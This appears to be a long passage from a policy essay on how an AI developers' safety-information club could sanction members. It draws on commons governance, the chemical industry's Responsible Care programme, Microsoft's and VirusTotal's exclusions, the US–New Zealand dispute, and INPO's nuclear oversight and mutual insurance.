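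Researchers also can't learn much from a written rule about what happens in practice. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, had written rules for graduated sanctions, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Some groups may hardly need sanctions. Frances Cleaver found that people in one district of Zimbabwe preferred to spend time reaching consensus, and that the village that cooperated best on water also cooperated in many other parts of life.

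The case descriptions may be uneven. A researcher explaining a community's success may be more likely to mention its monitoring and penalties than one describing a failure. Baggio and colleagues compared their coding with the earlier one and found enough disagreement to call for better coding guidelines.

The reviews are therefore more useful for finding things to try than for predicting how much they would help. They also cover villages and user groups, which are usually much larger than a club of three to six companies and whose members depend on one another in ways that AI developers do not.

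### Why expulsion costs a club more than a fishery

When a fishing community expels someone, the others can catch more fish. When a safety club expels a contributor, the others receive less information.

Suppose five boats share a bay that can supply 100 fish a week without running down the stock, so each can take 20. If the group expels one boat, the others can take 25 each. In the earlier example of a safety club with five equal members, expelling one would instead cut what each of the others receives from 8 to 6.

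Users of a commons can gain by carrying out a threat of expulsion, so there is a risk that they will expel someone who has done nothing wrong. If villages banished people only occasionally, even when the remaining villagers might have gained a larger harvest, a club whose members would lose by an expulsion would probably expel people less often.

The contrast with safety clubs is smaller when a commons needs a lot of work to maintain. In the irrigation associations that Ostrom studied in the Philippines, each membership share obliged its holder to contribute a day's work in every work season, so losing a member meant losing that labour. But the association could give the vacant share to another farmer, while a safety club would have no replacement.

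Breaches are also easier to see in a commons than in a safety club. A farmer who takes water out of turn leaves someone else without it, and that person has good reason to complain.

Club members' outside options also differ from those of commons users. Cox and colleagues report several studies in which access to outside markets weakened cooperation, in some cases apparently because people depended less on the shared resource. Developers may likewise depend less on a club than a farmer does on the only canal that reaches his land.

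### Which principles carry over

A fishing village needs clear boundaries to limit the total catch. An information-sharing club could admit another member without using up any information, but it still needs clear boundaries because it can't punish anyone by withholding findings that outsiders also receive.

The principle that benefits should match contributions applies most directly to these clubs. It had strong support in both reviews, and a club could follow it by reducing access for members that share less than they should.

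Monitors who answer to the members should also help, though their job would be harder. A club could make monitoring easier by organising work so that members see what others are doing. In one Japanese village, each household sent one adult to cut winter fodder, and they worked side by side in a line. Developers could run some safety tests jointly, so that several companies would see a result at the same time.

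Graduated sanctions carry over from commons to information-sharing clubs, except for the last step, expulsion. A Japanese village could confiscate an offender's harvest, or even banish him, without leaving less for everyone else to gather. A club that expels a valuable contributor loses the information that member would have shared, so its heavier penalties would have to be ones that don't end those contributions, such as reduced access or penance.

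Quick ways of settling disputes may matter even more in a club than in a village. Ostrom pointed out that farmers can disagree about what counts as following a rule that each must send someone for a day to clean the canals. A farmer might send a child, or someone who stops after four hours. Club members would likewise have to decide whether a developer's vague report counted as a contribution before they could punish the developer for it.

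A group of six can easily let its members help write the rules, and it would gain little from several layers of organisation. Because the members are rivals, their right to organise depends partly on competition law.

### A trade association that relied on peer pressure

Like a safety club, a trade association is made up of competing companies. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme the American Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989.

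An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 percent. According to Jennifer Nash, who has studied environmental codes in several industries, trade associations have introduced such codes only where the public and government consider an industry unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control itself.

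All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes included more than 100 management practices, but they did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so.

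The American version of Responsible Care was not unusually weak. *Voluntary Codes*, a Canadian collection of case studies, notes that many countries' chemical associations did not even make the programme a condition of membership.

King and Lenox considered several ways the programme might work without penalties. Executives might be embarrassed if their peers saw them falling behind, companies might adopt new values, and members might learn better methods from one another. But membership could also make a careless company look responsible, which might give it less reason to improve.

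### How the researchers measured its effect

The researchers used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. The number of participating companies in their data rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by the size of accidental spill that a company had to report, giving more weight to chemicals with lower reporting thresholds, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

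Large factories usually pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. To allow for this, King and Lenox predicted each facility's emissions from its size *s*, using a separate equation for each type of product and each year:

predicted emissions = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²

They scored each facility's performance by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. They then averaged these scores for each company, giving larger facilities more weight, and compared how members and non-members changed from year to year.

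Companies were more likely to be members of the programme if they polluted more than others of their type, were larger or better known, or worked in dirtier parts of the industry. Heavy polluters had the most to learn, so their high share of the membership does not by itself mean the programme failed. A safety club might likewise do some good by admitting a developer with weak safety practices.

Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members. In the main company-level comparison, they improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference was no longer significant in a second analysis, which compared each company with its own record at other times to remove the effect of lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that Responsible Care made its members worse, but more confident that it had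 not made them improve faster than other companies.

The second analysis is also limited, because it can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start.

The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990. Members of Responsible Care, however, improved no faster than they had before the programme. This may be because Responsible Care drew attention to companies outside it, which then came under more pressure to clean up. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate what the programme achieved.

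Other differences between companies could also have affected the results. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement. The emissions data also could not show whether members had fewer worker accidents or managed their suppliers better.

### Would the threat of expulsion have helped?

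King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Their study is weaker evidence that sanctions would have solved the problem, because they did not observe Responsible Care with penalties in force. They cited the American nuclear industry's peer body as a more successful example, but that body also had fewer members, less competition among them and the backing of a powerful regulator.

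Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, drew on this and later studies to discuss three problems with such programmes: poor performers may join to improve their image, members may make less effort once they have joined, and companies may leave the work to others. A believable threat of expulsion could encourage members to keep up their effort and also deter poor performers, who have little reason to join if they expect to be expelled.

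Lenox and Nash (2003) compared trade association programmes with and without expulsion. Such comparisons have the same limitation as the studies of commons, because associations choose their own rules and one whose members already behave well may find it easier to adopt an expulsion rule.

A club of three to six AI developers should have less trouble with poor performers joining for appearances, because the founders can choose whom to invite. A bigger concern is that members may make less effort after they join. A developer could attend every meeting and tell customers and regulators that it belongs to the club while sharing only minor findings.

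A safety club has one advantage over Responsible Care. King and Lenox observed that chemical companies were mainly protecting a shared reputation, which their association could defend through public relations even if pollution did not fall. Public relations can't fix the problem a developer has when it misses a warning about its own model, so members of a safety club have more reason to care whether the others actually contribute.

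### Outside checks

King and Lenox suggested that enforcement may need "informed outsiders", such as regulators, independent certifiers or campaign groups that publish companies' results. Outsiders are less likely than members to use penalties to gain an advantage over competitors, and competition law often limits what an association can do to its own members. But outsiders need good information. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American factories had to report their emissions publicly, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable record exists of the safety findings that AI developers could have shared.

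Responsible Care later moved towards outside checks. According to a reply to the research quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a new management system had replaced the old codes, and the programme now included a mandatory security scheme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credits the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He also argues that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

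Verification helps an association find out who is breaking its rules, but the association must still be willing to act. The chemical association had about 180 members, so expelling any one of them would usually have done little harm to the rest, and its written policy allowed expulsion. It still expelled no one in the programme's first decade, which shows that a club may fail to expel an offender even when it could easily do without that member.

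## Clubs that cut off a member they could spare

The American chemical association could have expelled a member without losing much, but never did. Microsoft, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and the United States government each wholly or partly cut off participants in an information-sharing arrangement. Each decided alone, and none depended much on what the excluded party supplied.

### How Microsoft warns security firms

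Microsoft releases most fixes for security flaws on one Tuesday a month. Attackers can study a fix to work out what the flaw was, then attack customers who haven't installed it. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given security firms details of flaws in advance, so that their products can block attacks as soon as the fixes come out. The details sometimes include proof-of-concept code, which triggers the flaw. Security firms can use this code to test their products, but attackers can also use it to develop attacks.

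Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not sell tools for attacking networks. Under Microsoft's earlier rules, new partners got the details 24 hours before the fixes were released. Experienced partners that sent Microsoft information about threats could get the details five days before the release. A partner that fell short of the programme's minimum objectives risked suspension and possibly expulsion.

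This programme has one main supplier, unlike a club of AI developers. Microsoft provides the early details, and partners mostly send back reports of the attacks they see.

### An expulsion in 2012

In 2011 the Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. He sold it to the Zero Day Initiative, a Hewlett-Packard programme that buys such discoveries. Microsoft released a fix on 13 March 2012 and learned two days later that code for crashing unpatched computers was public. Wee (2012), writing for Microsoft in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, said the code appeared to match details the company had given its partners.

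PCR's *Microsoft fingers Chinese firm in RDP flaw leak* (2012) reports that a program on a Chinese website contained a data packet that Auriemma had built himself for his report on the flaw. This showed that someone had leaked his material, but not who. Auriemma accused Microsoft. Others suspected Auriemma or the Zero Day Initiative, and both denied it.

Seven weeks after the code appeared, Microsoft named the Chinese network-security company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies as the source and removed it from the programme (Burt, 2012, *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*). The leak broke DPTech's non-disclosure agreement, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. Microsoft had not announced a warning or suspension beforehand.

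Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what DPTech had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. It could withhold this because it didn't need anyone else's vote to drop DPTech. In a club of four AI developers, the accuser would have to convince at least some of the others, and might have to reveal its own security methods to do so.

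DPTech lost its head start on Microsoft's fixes. It could still study each fix on the day of release, but its customers would wait longer for protection than those of rivals in the programme. The other partners lost almost nothing, since Microsoft kept sending them the same details. Thirteen years later, The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) listed 19 Chinese partners, and DPTech was not among them, so it probably never rejoined.

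Microsoft also removed Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the United States imposed export controls on them. Neither removal was a punishment for breaking the programme's rules.

### What Microsoft knew about the SharePoint attacks

In mid-May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher at a hacking competition in Berlin demonstrated a weakness in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management software. Microsoft planned to release a fix on 8 July. It notified its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

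Attackers were trying to exploit the flaws by 7 July, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups and a third group, probably based in China, among the attackers, but did not establish how they had learned of the flaws.

Several security experts suspected a leak from the programme, because the attacks began just before the fix and several groups attacked at once. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating the possibility. The company had reportedly also looked into two Chinese partners after attacks on its Exchange email software in 2021. The Chinese government denied involvement in the SharePoint attacks.

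The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves in the seven weeks after the Berlin competition. A partner might also have passed on the details because Chinese law required it. Since 2021, companies in China have had to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Dakota Cary, a consultant quoted by The Wire China, found that the country's foreign intelligence service can see those reports. Twelve of the 19 Chinese partners also had agreements to supply flaws to a database the service runs.

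### Less access for a whole group of partners

On 20 August 2025, Microsoft confirmed that it had stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*, these partners would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fixes. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) dates the change to July.

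The FDD think-tank brief *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) took the decision as apparent confirmation that programme information was reaching Chinese government hackers. Microsoft did not confirm this in its statements. It declined to discuss the state of its investigation or name the restricted companies, and it could have made the same decision because it thought the risk was too high.

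Microsoft's current rules give the restricted partners six hours' notice, which is slightly better than what Windows Central described.

| Type of partner | Notice under the earlier rules | Notice under the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Basic tier, no duty to report flaws to a government | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Basic tier, with such a duty | 24 hours | 6 hours, without proof-of-concept code |
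| Experienced partner that shares information about threats | 5 days | 5 days, but only if it has no such duty |

China's 48-hour reporting deadline makes the five-day tier especially risky. A Chinese company that learned of a flaw five days early might have to report it before Microsoft released the fix. With six hours' notice, it could wait until the fix was out and still meet the deadline, although it could choose to report sooner.

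At least ten of the 19 Chinese companies remain on Microsoft's list of partners. The programme had lost little by expelling one company, but expelling all 19 would have removed nearly a fifth of its roughly 100 partners, including some that protect Microsoft's customers in China. Adam Kozy, another consultant quoted by The Wire China, thought Chinese partners were still useful because the United States learns from them what China can do.

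The restriction depends on the law a company is subject to, so Microsoft did not have to do the difficult work of proving who leaked. But this also weakens the incentive to behave well, because a Chinese company that has guarded every secret gets the same six hours as one that has leaked without being caught. The restriction limits the damage from leaks better than it deters them.

AI developers could use a similar rule for a member whose government can demand its files. They could tell that member that a weakness exists and how to block it, but withhold the prompts or code that exploit it.

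### VirusTotal and the companies that only took

VirusTotal, which Google owns, lets anyone submit a suspicious file and see which antivirus scanners flag it as malware. According to VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016), users originally got the scanners' verdicts, and in exchange the antivirus companies that provided the scanners got new samples of malware.

Subscribers could also collect the verdicts automatically, and some security companies did so without providing a scanner. Trend Micro, an antivirus company, complained that some smaller firms had built their business on the shared data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses*, it accused them of using other companies' verdicts instead of their own lists of known malware. Trend Micro competed with these firms, so it had an interest in stopping them, but the practice it described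 was free-riding in the strict sense.

On 4 May 2016, VirusTotal announced that companies that scan files for malware would have to add their scanners to its public service to keep receiving other companies' verdicts. New scanners would also need a certificate or independent reviews that met an industry testing body's standards. The second requirement made it harder for a company to qualify by contributing a useless scanner.

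VirusTotal could enforce the rule without investigating anyone, because its public reports list each scanner by name and so showed which companies had provided one. The penalty was limited, since companies without a scanner on the service could still obtain the files themselves.

Palo Alto Networks (2016), a large security company that subscribed to VirusTotal, told customers five days later that the change would not affect them. It said it would still receive all the files and did not rely on outside services to decide which were malicious. The company had a reason to play down any loss, but if it was right, the rule gave the company little incentive to contribute.

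Some companies did contribute, including CrowdStrike, one of the newer security firms, which announced in August 2016 that it had added its scanner to VirusTotal. CrowdStrike's decision doesn't show how many of the affected companies complied, or how many preferred to do without the verdicts. Companies that joined also had to let rivals and customers see which files their scanners missed.

Others had nothing suitable to contribute. In the security forum thread *So I guess WinAntiRansom has indeed abandoned their VT integration?*, jamescv7 and Ray Redbad discussed WinAntiRansom, a small product without the usual kind of scanner. One of them reported that its developer had lost access to VirusTotal without notice and could not even pay for it. The report is second-hand, but it points to a problem with requiring one kind of contribution. A small AI developer might have few incidents to report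 but a good method for testing models, and a club that counted only incident reports would treat it as a free-rider.

When VirusTotal cut off the companies that didn't provide scanners, the contributing companies lost no verdicts. VirusTotal also limited its own loss because it could still sell the excluded companies access to the files.

Trend Micro argued in a TechBeacon article that VirusTotal was only enforcing a principle that had always applied. If so, VirusTotal had relied on an unwritten understanding for 12 years before making it a condition of access. Like the student groups studied by Dannenberg and colleagues, VirusTotal adopted an exclusion rule only after it had seen free-riding, but it owned the service and so needed nobody's consent.

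### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

New Zealand has long shared signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in an arrangement now known as the Five Eyes. In the 1980s it also belonged to ANZUS, a military alliance with Australia and the United States. The United States restricted New Zealand's access to intelligence over a dispute unrelated to how much intelligence New Zealand shared.

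In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government that barred nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed warships from its ports. The United States refused on principle to say whether a ship carried nuclear weapons, so the ban in effect kept out the whole American navy. The United States tested the ban in early 1985 with the destroyer USS Buchanan, and New Zealand turned the ship away, according to the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*.

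In March 1985, Herbert's *N.Z. has ‘withdrawn’ co-operation* reported the American ambassador as saying that his government had spent seven months trying to persuade New Zealand to accept ship visits. The United States then suspended most military cooperation. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* identifies joint exercises and agreements to share military intelligence as the most important losses. In August 1986, the United States also suspended its obligation under ANZUS to defend New Zealand.

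Accounts differ on how much intelligence New Zealand lost. The Wilson Center describes an end to American intelligence sharing. But according to *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, in the country's official encyclopedia, Te Ara, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency stayed in the five-country network throughout the dispute. The agency opened a second interception station, at Waihopai, in 1989. Most likely, the United States withheld much of its military intelligence but did not remove New Zealand from the signals network.

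Some military links survived too. Wilson, in *‘U.S. links continue’*, reported in 1989 that declassified American documents showed low-level cooperation still going on.

This partial exclusion suited the United States. New Zealand's navy was small, so the Americans could do without joint exercises. If they had forced the country out of the signals network, all four remaining members might have lost what New Zealand's stations collected in the South Pacific. The United States could also threaten to go further. The NZ Herald describes a March 1986 letter in which a New Zealand minister recalled the next American ambassador asking whether he realised what was at stake.

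The exclusion failed to change New Zealand's policy. New Zealand wrote its ban into law in 1987 and has kept it since. American officials may also have wanted to discourage other allies from imposing similar bans. The exclusion could have succeeded at that, but it is hard to know which bans other governments would otherwise have considered.

The ambassador had said in 1985 that the door was still open, but New Zealand's return took about 25 years. ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections, dates the official improvement in relations from a 2007 meeting between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Helen Clark. By then New Zealand had supported American operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. The two countries formally ended the dispute with the Wellington Declaration in 2010. The restrictions on intelligence seem to have ended quietly around the same time.

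New Zealand's suspension had no end date. The country could regain full access only by giving up a popular policy or by waiting until the United States cared less about that policy. A safety club that suspends a member could avoid such a long stalemate by setting an end date or conditions for return at the start.

### Why these exclusions were cheap

The excluded parties had much less to withhold than those that excluded them. Microsoft had the details of the flaws, and DPTech was only one of its many partners. VirusTotal controlled access to the verdicts, and the companies it cut off had supplied none. The United States had far more intelligence than New Zealand, but it kept working with New Zealand on signals intelligence, where New Zealand did have something to offer.

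A dominant AI developer could treat a smaller one in much the same way. In the earlier example of a club with one major developer, M could cut what it sends a single offender from 6 per period to just over 1 without driving the offender out, provided the offender had nowhere else to go. M would still receive the offender's findings.

A dominant member can also punish conduct that has nothing to do with sharing. The United States reduced New Zealand's access to intelligence because New Zealand banned visits by nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. A leading AI developer could similarly threaten to withhold warnings from a rival that supported a law it opposed. A club could guard against this by listing the breaches that justify a penalty and requiring the other members to approve each one, though the dominant member might still send its most useful findings late.

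Of the three, only VirusTotal punished a failure to contribute. Microsoft expelled DPTech for a leak, and the United States acted against New Zealand over a policy. New Zealand had announced its ban publicly, investigators could trace the 2012 leak through code left on a website, and VirusTotal could see which scanners were missing from its own reports. If an AI developer keeps quiet about a dangerous test result, the other members have no comparable sign that something is missing.

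## Clubs that needed the member they wanted to punish

Microsoft could drop DPTech because it lost almost nothing by doing so. American nuclear operators could not so freely expel the owner of a badly run power station, because the station would still have been there, and still dangerous, afterward. When an international marine science council suspended Russia, the difficulty was that Russia held part of the data on several Arctic fish stocks. An association of computer security teams suspended Huawei even though only Huawei could repair its products.

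### Why one nuclear accident hurts every operator

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards on top of stricter government rules. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO.

Nuclear operators had a selfish reason to watch one another. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that after the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, regardless of who owned them.

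*Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees, was the first in-depth account of how Three Mile Island changed the American nuclear industry, and its title describes the operators' position. In an early example given by Trout, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing details about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

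INPO needs its members for a different reason than the smaller firms in the earlier example needed M. With 26 member utilities around 2010, it could have managed without any one utility's reports. But if it had expelled a careless operator, the others would have lost information about the plant and influence over it, and an accident there would have hurt them just as much. Expulsion therefore makes least sense against the worst performer. AI developers could face both problems at once if the member with the most valuable findings were also the one most likely to cause an accident.

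The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses American reactors, says in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the operators gave INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on individual members.

### How INPO inspects and grades plants

The National Commission described the system as it worked around 2010, when INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing and reviewing the report.

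INPO also watches plants between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explains that INPO collects data on each plant's equipment, power output and number of events, and turns them into indicators. A company can use these to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. A nuclear consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* said that INPO's oversight "goes well beyond what the NRC does."

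INPO posts useful findings on a private website for all members, with the plant's name removed. Only site managers and the utilities' chief executives see the assessments. An AI safety club could do the same, although in a club of four developers, members might easily guess which one had a particular problem.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, 40 to 50 percent got a 2, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant operational problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

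### Pressure on the people in charge

Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1.

The system draws executives' attention to problems they might otherwise leave to their staff. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

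INPO can do more than embarrass a member. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies during its first 15 years to shut plants down, or to delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems. It can take formal follow-up action against a company that doesn't respond. The members' executives sit on INPO's board and support these actions, so a company that resists faces opposition from its peers as well as from INPO's staff.

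### Three years of warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. On 11 January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a long confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. The letter is now public because Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC. In it, Pate listed what INPO had done since 1984.

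| Date | INPO's finding or action | Whom INPO told |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Performance was declining | Chief executive and chief operating officer |
| December 1985 | Grade 5, after an early inspection | The same two, followed by a special letter because they were defensive |
| April 1986 | A follow-up visit found more problems with operators | Chief executive |
| October 1986 | Grade 4, after another early inspection | Chief executive |
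| August 1987 | Changes were unlikely to last | Committee of the board |
| September 1987 | Grade 5 again | Chief executive |
| January 1988 | Senior managers were responsible and should be held to account | Committee of the board, with copies requested for outsiders |

For more than two years, private pressure on the top executives achieved little. INPO also missed the worst of the problem. In late 1986, just after INPO had raised the plant's grade from 5 to 4, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to help make control-room staff more professional. The engineers found operators sleeping on duty. They told the company's management, and when that had no effect, they told the NRC.

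The NRC ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987. The National Commission says INPO's concerns prompted the order, but Pate's letter attributes it to the reports of sleeping operators. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also lists inattentive operators among the reasons. The engineers' reports were probably the immediate cause, though years of poor reviews from INPO and the NRC may have made the agency more willing to act on them.

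The company then asked INPO to set up a panel of five industry advisers, but sent the NRC a recovery plan without giving the panel a proper chance to review it. The chief operating officer told Pate that outside consultants had traced the problems to the plant and found no fault with head office. The next day, the president of the consulting firm told Pate the opposite, and said the company's top executives had heard this weeks earlier.

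In December 1987 the company at first refused to let INPO see its internal investigation. After Pate insisted, it let an INPO manager read a seven-inch stack of interview records. Interviewees reported video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. INPO still depended on insiders for these facts, even though it had been inspecting the plant for years. Its access was far better than AI developers are likely to give their rivals.

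### How INPO used outsiders

In his letter of January 1988, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." He objected that the company had punished operators and plant managers but nobody at head office, and that its reorganisation had left mostly the same people in charge.

He also asked the chief executive to pass the letter to the company's insurer, the other utilities that owned part of Peach Bottom, and the head of the NRC. These were the outsiders with the most power over Philadelphia Electric. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) recorded that INPO had also asked for public disclosure.

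Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January with a note arguing that it raised "no new substantive issues." He resigned five days later, and James Everett, the chief executive, retired in April. The *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* by the campaign group TMI-Alert connects both departures to INPO's criticism. Trout, citing Rees, says INPO orchestrated the firings by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter reads more like an open demand than a leak, since Pate told the board exactly whom he wanted to inform.

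The board faced other pressures besides INPO's letter. The shutdown was costing the company about $5 million a month for replacement electricity, and the NRC had already rejected the company's attempt to blame the plant's staff. In July 1988 three of the co-owners sued. By August the company had lost more than $90 million, according to TMI-Alert. That month the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest it had ever imposed on a company, but small compared with the cost of keeping the reactors shut.

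The case therefore can't show that peer pressure alone would have removed the executives, but it does show how a club can punish a member without losing it. Philadelphia Electric stayed in INPO, and INPO kept inspecting Peach Bottom, while the executives INPO blamed lost their jobs. If expelling a company would hurt everyone else, a club can try to make the people who run the company face consequences for the breach.

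AI developers could copy part of this by agreeing in advance that the club may report a member's serious breach to that member's board. This would work only if the board had the power and the will to act, so it would do little to deter a founder who controlled most of the votes.

### An insurer that cares about membership

The operators also jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants, decontamination costs, and losses when a plant can't produce power. A company that leaves INPO must tell NEIL promptly and show how it will replace INPO's oversight. The National Commission reported that this had never happened, and that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover if it did.

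NEIL also charges less for sites with the best INPO grades. A poorly run plant therefore pays more but stays in the club and keeps receiving its help. This kind of linked penalty could deter M in the earlier example. The link already existed at Peach Bottom, because Philadelphia Electric had agreed in 1984, as a condition of its insurance, that INPO would send NEIL every evaluation of its reactors.

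A mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, has good reason to carry out its threats. Its members pay for one another's losses, so they save money by charging a dangerous plant more or refusing to cover it. If NEIL's members expelled a plant, they would lose only its premium, and they might be glad to stop sharing its risk. By contrast, the smaller members of an AI club would lose findings if they expelled M.

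No company has left INPO, so the threat to cancel a departing member's insurance is untested. Companies may stay because they believe the threat, or simply because membership is worth having anyway.

### How much depends on the regulator

Claims Journal reported that INPO works because chief executives are involved and its private reviews are tough, rather than because of federal authority or costly penalties. This is plausible for ordinary cases, since most executives would rather fix a plant than explain a poor INPO rating of 4 to 25 of their peers.

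Peach Bottom is strong evidence that the hard cases are different. Everett and Austin had heard INPO's criticisms repeatedly, but both left only after the NRC had shut the reactors and refused to accept the company's account. INPO's members could not close another company's plant themselves.

INPO now meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants, so a company that ignores INPO can expect a government agency to hear of it. Trout also cites research by Rees and the regulation scholar Neil Gunningham, who argued that the continuing threat of stricter regulation helps keep the industry's own system working.

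Regulators can also be reluctant to punish. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, NRC inspectors were so worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in late 2001 that they prepared an emergency order to shut it. Senior officials did not issue the order, partly to protect the plant's finances. In February 2002, workers found a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel that neither government nor industry inspections had prevented.

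American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. Slides by Ellis, a former head of INPO, list large gains in reliability, and the National Commission reports that the industry cut "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. But government rules, equipment and training changed over the same years, so nobody can attribute all of the improvement to INPO. Ellis also called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient."

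INPO's methods would also be hard to apply to AI. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, praised INPO's monitoring but warned that some mechanisms don't transfer easily between industries. Nuclear utilities could lend each other inspectors because they competed little for customers. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers examine its systems for two weeks would risk revealing how it trains its models.

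### Would a mutual insurer work for AI?

Trout thinks AI developers are hostages of one another too. A disaster caused by one could turn the public and governments against them all, but in the meantime a company that cuts corners gains on its rivals. He says the Frontier Model Forum could be the start of an INPO for AI, but that it has "a very long way to go."

Trout's remedy is for governments to require a few leading developers to insure against specific catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more each. Insurers could not exclude the largest dangers, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure. He expects ordinary insurers would not offer this much cover. Governments would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover at a higher price if they didn't.

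Developers could not meet the requirement through an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. If the largest developers could insure themselves, they would not need the mutual, and it would have no leverage over the members it most needed to influence.

Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund his research. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have argued that insurers struggle to tell which companies are most at risk from cyberattacks and would find it harder still with AI. Trout replies that insurers can require particular precautions even when they can't price each company's risk precisely. He also points out that nuclear insurers' premiums once implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor, while the government estimated one in every 20,000. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

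Others worry that insurers would lobby against stronger liability laws, or that private oversight would leave governments without expertise. Trout found little evidence that insurers had driven past changes in liability law. He is more tentative about government expertise, accepting the concern but arguing that private and public oversight can reinforce each other, as in nuclear power.

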